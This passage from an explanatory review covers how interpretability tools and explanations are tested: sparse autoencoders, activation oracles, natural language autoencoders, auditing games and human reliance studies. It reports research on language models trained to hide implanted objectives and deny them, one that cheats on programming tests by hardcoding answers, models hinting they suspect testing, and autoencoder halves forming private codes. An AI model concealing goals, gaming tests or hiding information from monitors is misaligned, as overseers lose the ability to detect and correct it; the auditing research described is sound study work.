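| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | Not applicable |
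| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on the labels, which tend to describe single words instead of broader ideas. The detection results support this explanation, since choosing features from labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap between sparse autoencoders and difference in means. But counting words did almost as well without using the model, so the detection task was not very demanding. Choosing features from labelled examples also didn't help with steering.

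In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Linear probes on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although Google DeepMind has since published Gemma Scope 2, another collection of tools of this kind.

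Whether sparse autoencoders are good for steering is still disputed. One reply from their defenders is that critics chose the wrong features. *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark, cites a paper by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov titled *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. Wu and colleagues had already tried choosing features by what activates them, so the right features are presumably those with the right effect on the output. The other main reply is that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues this using AxBench's ratings on Gemma 2 with labels from Stack Exchange forums.

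The other reply is that the benchmarks test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends them as tools for discovery. Wu and colleagues concede that the supervised methods in their comparison need someone to name the concept first. A lender who already suspects that postcode influences the model can compare activations from forms with different postcodes, and AxBench suggests that this will work better than looking for a labelled feature. A sparse autoencoder might still reveal an influence that nobody had thought to look for.

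### Random baselines

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised models, whose parameters still have their random starting values and which have therefore learned nothing from text. Automatically generated labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained models. This resembles the failures of saliency maps when researchers scrambled a classifier's parameters. A random model still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to "London" and earn an accurate label. A high score is therefore no evidence that the feature reflects anything the model has learned.

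Researchers can also randomise parts of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a study cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), found that partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on several standard measures. One possible reply is that trained models have more abstract features, and that the usual scores don't measure abstraction. If so, a vendor should report how its labels score against a random baseline, and use a test that the baseline fails.

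Despite these problems, Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the known failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. It also proposes a common framework for evaluation, because the field still lacks one.

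### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they studied. They inserted the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and followed them with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They used about one million training examples of three kinds: questions about instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The researchers knew the right answers from the original text.

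The main tests used models with implanted secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle, which had not been trained on activations from these models, named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, open-weight models learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It gave the right favourite food, sport or other detail about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a model without oracle training. These results are good evidence that oracles can extract information that isn't in the prompt. But most of the answers were wrong, and they may sound as confident as the right ones because the training didn't teach the oracles to express doubt.

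A correct answer can also mislead, through what researchers call text inversion. Suppose an evaluator asks an oracle whether the loan model represents an applicant's neighbourhood as poor. The oracle might recover the postcode from the activation and answer from its own knowledge of the area. Its answer would be right about the neighbourhood, but it would not be evidence that the loan model had linked the postcode to poverty.

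Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce this problem, along with invented details and vague answers. They split models' chains of thought in two and trained oracles to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also found that how well an oracle appears to perform depends on the measure used. On one test of whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". Yet its probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated flattering from non-flattering cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

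Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly also helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3 per cent were right, but these covered only about a fifth of the questions. Repetition also doesn't reveal mistakes that the oracle makes every time.

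### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by checking whether its description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trained them for three Claude models:

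1. Make two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, will turn an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, will turn those paragraphs back into an activation.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts, and train both copies on pairs of activations and summaries.
3. Have the verbaliser describe new activations. Train it by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use, and train the reconstructor to rebuild the activations more accurately.
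4. Penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from its initial style, so that its descriptions stay readable.

In step 2, the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about". The examples therefore sounded like reports of thoughts, which is partly why the descriptions do too.

The main training score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

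A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and the three autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a description can score well without relating to the activation's meaning, so they ran other tests. On five tasks, a reader could recover more known information from the descriptions as training went on. The gains were sometimes small, such as from 83 to 86 per cent on classification questions.

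Interventions provided stronger evidence. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports what the description suggested about the rhyme, but not its other statements.

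The researchers also used descriptions to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. Such signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never wrote about any suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that this would also happen if the internal state only registered how artificial the prompts looked, so the experiments don't establish that Claude believed it was being tested.

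### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

Suppose a natural language autoencoder describes one of the loan model's activations as "loan form, poor area, heading for refusal because of low income". The reconstructor may need only the first three ideas to rebuild the activation. If so, changing "low income" to "postcode" would leave the reconstruction just as good, so the training score could not show which reason was right.

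Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became:

dependence on a claim = score with the original claim − score with the claim changed

Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from an autoencoder for Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model. The reconstructions were good, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they detectably depended on only about 2 per cent of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method often missed information known to be in the activation. Even so, the score mostly reflected the general subject of the text. Reconstruction remained good after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words.

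*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor could identify which of two whole descriptions better fitted an activation. It identified the right description in all 320 comparisons where the other described a different activation. When the wrong description differed from the right one only in one false claim, the reconstructor was correct 60.2 per cent of the time. This is hard to distinguish from guessing, because the sample was small (n = 35) and the standard error was 6.7 points. The reconstructor also had an advantage over any human reader, because it could compare the descriptions with the actual activation.

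False claims are common in these descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were contradicted by the source text or absent from it. In an example from Qwen 2.5, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These rates may overstate how many claims were false, since a true statement about the model's plans might also be absent from the text. The descriptions were still informative enough for a reader to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

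Better reconstruction doesn't reliably reduce false claims. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in theirs stayed roughly constant. They also found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. They advise readers to give more weight to claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and to trust broad themes more than details. In one case, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

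A reconstructor can depend on a false claim. In Dingeto's experiments with artificial stories and marketplaces, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser's false wording carried real information to the reconstructor. Some of this wording described facts that the model hadn't yet read. The codes became apparent when an independently trained reconstructor could not use them. Private codes may be less of a problem in the released tools, since Denamganaï found that paraphrasing descriptions did little harm, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes.

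Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations rather than for helping to rebuild a single one. It slowed the growth of unsupported claims but can still reward false wording. Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its activations. On a small model, this raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.96 for separating true claims about those facts from false ones. The developer must choose the facts in advance, so a lender could check claims about the postcode but not about an influence nobody had considered.

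## Testing whether interpretability tools help an investigator

A description of an activation can contain false details and still point an auditor towards a real problem. The loan model's vendor might therefore ask people to judge its tools by whether an auditor who has them discovers the influence of the postcode more often than one who doesn't. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better an investigator does with a tool than the same investigator does without it.

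### Auditing games

To measure uplift, testers need a problem that they know about and the investigators don't. In an auditing game they create one:

1. Train a model to have a certain behaviour, such as declining applicants from certain postcodes. Researchers call a model with an implanted behaviour a model organism.
2. In many games, also train the model not to admit the behaviour when someone asks about it.
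3. Hand the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and give the tool to only some of them.
4. Compare how often the investigators identify the behaviour with and without the tool.

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams did so by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. This shows that people can find a concealed objective with such tools.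 But four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which don't remember earlier runs.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri's team trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only handles the test cases.

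Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The researchers implanted a behaviour with either 40,000 invented documents that describe it or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. To prevent confessions, they trained the model on transcripts from which they had removed the confession. In the stronger version, they also trained it away from the original transcripts, which still contained the confession.

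The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This scoring is generous because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool.

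| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
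| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Five others read or alter activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into words. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing it, these five raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models with the same weaker training that had learned from conversations. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

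Averages can hide cases where a tool helps a lot. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone raised specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features about governance and regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8. Even here, the autoencoder wasn't the best choice, because the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two techniques that only change the prompt.

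Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to reach the right answer even when it had good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles instead of checking the model's code for hardcoded answers. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted its budget on them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. A more capable investigator might make fewer of these mistakes, so the results don't show how much the tools would help the best current models.

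### When the model would have answered anyway

A tool may reveal only what an investigator could have learned by asking the model. If the loan model says, when asked, that it uses postcodes, an auditor gains nothing from a tool that finds a postcode feature. Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to control for this. Their models decide yes or no from ten labelled fields, using a randomly chosen rule that involves one to four of them. Some models learned to give their true rule as the reason for their answer, some learned to give a false rule, and the rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

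The researchers also put the problem formally. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the examples the investigator has seen, V the model's stated reason, and W the tool's output. The best possible gain in accuracy from adding the tool is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the tool merely repeats the stated reason, I is zero and so is the gain.

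Every investigator saw the same ten cases with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, with or without the output of one tool, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers on 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct, with margins of error of about 2 percentage points.

| Information in addition to the ten cases | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
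|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model for its reasons worked better than any tool when those reasons were true. When they were false or missing, only the two gradient methods clearly helped. Zhong and colleagues then examined what accounted for the variation in each method's scores for the fields. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation with relevance patching and about 2 per cent with the logit lens. Which field it was accounted for 47 per cent of the variation with the logit lens. The logit lens scores evidently reflected what the form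 contained rather than how the model used it.

A simple program that averaged the decision rules consistent with the ten cases scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent, about as well as gradients, without using the model's internals. The program had an advantage because it was designed to search for the right kind of rule. But real auditors often have some idea of what kind of rule to look for too, so the result suggests they can learn a lot from a few well-analysed examples.

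### Behaviours that nobody implanted

An implanted rule may differ from the problems that arise in ordinary training. To study the latter, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated pipeline with four steps:

1. Sample: run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen: have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
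3. Investigate: have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. Verify: have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named "max" and "min". Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds the second number to a random number from 0 to 9. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

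The researchers turned such experiments into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if at most 15, and discarded the rest. This gap makes it unlikely that chance variation decides a label. The false claims were still plausible, because the agent had thought each edit worth testing.

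A predictor model then read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs the predictor could make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. This tests simulatability, with the tool's output serving as the explanation. The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
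|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them worse. The result was the same for a second model under test, Qwen3-8B, and when the predictor could make more calls or read more tokens. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help. Adam Karvonen, who led the study, had also led the development of activation oracles, so bias against the tools is an unlikely explanation.

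The tools changed the predictor's answers but didn't reliably improve them. In one case, Gemma was asked which small model to use for a chatbot and recommended one that can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that stating explicitly that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change this recommendation. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder contained no sign that Gemma was considering whether the model could generate text, so the predictor rightly became more doubtful that the edit would help. In another case, Gemma was using a tool for the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting didn't matter.

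One problem is that the descriptions rarely connect a cause with its effect. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural language autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found the causal relationship stated explicitly for only three of them (0.6 per cent). Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. But adding these clues to predictions based on the conversation alone raised the AUROC by just 0.001, so the conversation apparently already contained nearly all of this information.

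The predictor had read-only access, so it couldn't edit the prompt or alter activations. Doing so would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The study therefore doesn't cover steering or activation patching, which are often the most convincing ways to test a claim about a model's internals. The highest score a predictor could reach is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the experiment.

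Predicting these results has little practical value in itself. A lender who wonders whether the postcode matters can change it and run the model again, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues use the task as a stand-in for questions that can't be settled by editing the prompt, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. The stand-in is imperfect, because a tool that doesn't help when the cause is visible in the conversation might still reveal something that the conversation doesn't contain. But people who rely on the tools for those harder questions can't check the answers, so failure on questions that can be checked should lower their confidence in the tools.

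### Training on the same experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, and their AUROC came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

The training also carried over to questions with planted hints, which it hadn't included. In one test, a user asked whether someone had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. The model then had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9 per cent where it hadn't. The larger model almost never answered yes before training,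 and afterwards it answered yes in only 11 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict.

Training models to write explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but Qwen3-8B didn't improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations described specific effects in confident language and were often wrong.

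The training provided no evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. When the researchers trained a Llama model on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

### Why implanted behaviours can be too easy to find

The tools that failed in the CHIVE study had all helped in earlier auditing games. One reason is that narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a single behaviour, leaves conspicuous traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found these traces with a subtraction:

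δ = mean(h_tuned − h_original)

Here h_tuned and h_original are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same text. The researchers averaged the difference over the opening tokens of 10,000 random web passages. They then converted δ into words, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". With δ added, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

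An agent that had these readings and could ask up to five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. Without the readings, an agent that could ask up to 50 questions did so for 39 per cent. But the traces appear to be a form of overfitting. In two of the three models that the researchers tested for overfitting, removing δ worsened the model's predictions on the fine-tuning documents but improved them on ordinary text. Broad training on chat left little or no trace. An auditor of a real product may also lack the original model to subtract.

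Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the different results. If a model has been trained to hide the word "moon", an activation oracle may report the moon during a conversation that never mentions it, and an investigator can notice that this is odd. In the CHIVE cases, the cause was already in the prompt, so a tool that reports "parameter names" while the model is reading them tells the investigator nothing new. The postcode's influence on the loan model would be like the CHIVE cases, because every form contains a postcode.

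Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, and recommended it. Szablewski and colleagues tested this and other remedies more widely. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly between methods, and a method that hid one quirk well might not hide another. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the success of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two, and made no real difference in four.

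Two methods of training a quirk into a model made the quirk consistently harder to find with activation oracles. One inserted the quirk into the original developer's data for a late stage of training, which is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. The other, distillation, trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models but only 16.3 per cent in distilled ones. An evaluator's result could therefore depend heavily on which kind of model they tested. All the models had about a billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to larger ones.

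### Damage that makes tools look worse

Unrealistic training can also make a tool look less useful than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that training had damaged them. They scored 86 per cent as well as the original model on ordinary chat, and another model could easily distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same rules using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This repaired much of the damage. The logit lens became more useful mainly on the models whose general knowledge and chat recovered most. Its poor result in *Pando* may therefore be partly due to the damage, though a correlation can't prove this.

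The same researchers implanted biases in medical models, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. Sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and a relative of the logit lens all helped uncover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor's reports on the age bias slightly worse. The auditor's performance without tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's chain of thought mentioned the bias. *Pando* controls for this problem. If the loan model often wrote "this postcode has many defaults" in its reasoning, an investigator would learn little more from a tool.

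### Are the tools only for suggesting hypotheses?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their natural language autoencoders make false statements, but recommend them for generating hypotheses that investigators can check by other means. In their best example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

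Karvonen and colleagues reply that investigators seldom lack hypotheses. They took four of the published case studies and described each behaviour without its cause. For each behaviour, they asked each of two older Claude models ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. In every case, the cause that the tool had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the translated prompts first in nine of ten attempts, but the newer Opus 4.5 did so in only three. Both models predate the published case studies, so they couldn't have learned the answers from them.

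The reply is convincing when someone has already noticed the behaviour. If asked why a lender's model might have declined an applicant, almost any chatbot would soon mention her address. The auditor struggles to decide which of several plausible causes is the real one, and CHIVE tests this. But there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have included clues by accident. A tool could also save time by ranking the right hypothesis first instead of third.

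The defence is stronger for behaviours that nobody has noticed. A tool that scans thousands of conversations might flag one in which the model represents something unexpected, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that this use differs from the one they tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with their tool did better than agents without it at finding the cause of the misbehaviour in the model from Marks and colleagues' game, even without access to the model's training data. This is evidence that the tool helps with discovery, but it comes from a single model with an implanted objective. In either use, evaluators should compare the tool's suggestions with guesses from a capable model that doesn't have the tool.

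### What a fair test of uplift needs

A test should compare an investigator who has the tool with an equally capable one who lacks it, and both should be as capable as the people or models that would do the real work. A tool can appear useful because it makes up for an investigator's poor questions. When Minder and colleagues repeated their test with a weaker agent, the readings gave a larger advantage.

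Both investigators also need the same budget, including any work done for them. In AuditBench, the limit of 25,000 tokens excluded tool output, and the three most successful tools gave the investigator many extra prompts written by a helper model, along with the tested model's responses. This extra work may explain part of their lead. The size of the budget also affects how much a tool helps. In *Pando*, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when the investigator had seen three cases and the model gave no true reasons, but by less than 5 points after ten cases. A lender who can run thousands of test applications may gain even less.

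Finally, someone other than the tool's makers should choose the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools using 12 of their 56 models. Those 12 included the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, which was their main success for sparse autoencoders. Several researchers who worked on the natural language autoencoder had also helped create the model from the Marks game. There is no sign that either team tried to favour its tools, but people who know a behaviour can easily build a tool that suits it. For the loan model, an outside group could train some copies to penalise a postcode, a school or a first name, using several training methods, and leave other copies unaltered to check for false alarms. The vendor would have to finish adjusting its tool before the group revealed which copies were which.

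## Testing whether explanations help the people who receive them

Most people who receive an explanation want to decide what to do, not to investigate the model. A loan officer wants to know whether to accept the model's recommendation, and an applicant wants to know what to do about a refusal. Researchers run experiments with such people to test whether an explanation helps them.

### How a human study works

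A study of loan officers might have four steps:

1. Choose past loans that borrowers have since either repaid or defaulted on, so that each case has a right answer. Include some on which the model's recommendation is wrong.
2. Randomly assign the officers to groups. One group sees only the recommendation, and another sees the same recommendation with an explanation. A third group often works without the model.
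3. Record each officer's decisions.
4. Separately, ask how confident the officers are and how much they trust the model.

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by comparing people who receive a recommendation and an explanation with people who receive only the recommendation. Without the recommendation-only group, they can't tell whether the explanation added anything. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 693 people tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones, with explanations from models trained in one of four ways. Researchers can use that design to rank the four methods, but not to show that any of them is better than no explanation.

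Reliance is how often people follow the advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In this invented example, the officers decide on 100 loans, and the model is right about 60 of them.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
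| Right recommendations accepted, out of 60 | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 16 | 22 |
| All recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 61 | 73 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 69 | 69 |

The explanation raised trust and agreement, but the officers accepted six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so their decisions were no better overall. In general,

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × C

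where a is the share of the advice that is right, R is how often people follow right advice, and C is how often they reach the correct answer despite wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call C the error recovery rate. When there are more than two options, rejecting the wrong answer isn't enough, because people also have to find the right one.

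The result therefore depends on how many wrong recommendations the researchers include. If the model had been right 90 per cent of the time and the officers had behaved the same way, the explanation would have raised their accuracy from 73.5 to 81 per cent. But they would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every recommendation. A study should report R and C separately, along with the model's accuracy on its own.

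### Predicting the model

People can also be the observers in a simulatability test. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 students predict the outputs of two small classifiers before and after seeing explanations. One classifier judged film reviews and the other predicted whether people had high incomes. In one test, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs for new inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an edited version. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students couldn't do well just by guessing the true label.

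Only two of the five methods clearly helped in any setting. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a similar known example raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. These were the only two significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. Practice may also have contributed, since every student took the test without explanations first, and the study had no group that repeated the test without explanations to measure that effect.

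### Deciding with a model's advice

Someone who can predict a model's answers may still not know when to overrule it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time without help, 89 per cent with the recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. The AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time.

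Explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes that also found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

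*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* also lists an earlier experiment on predicting loan defaults. On a scale where unaided people scored 0 and the AI scored 1, people who saw the AI's predictions and explanations scored 0.68, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

Language models write more fluent explanations than these older tools did, but fluency alone doesn't seem to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions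 more often, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people followed Theta's answers and how accurate people were, averaged over the cases where Theta was right and where it was wrong.

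| Theta's answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

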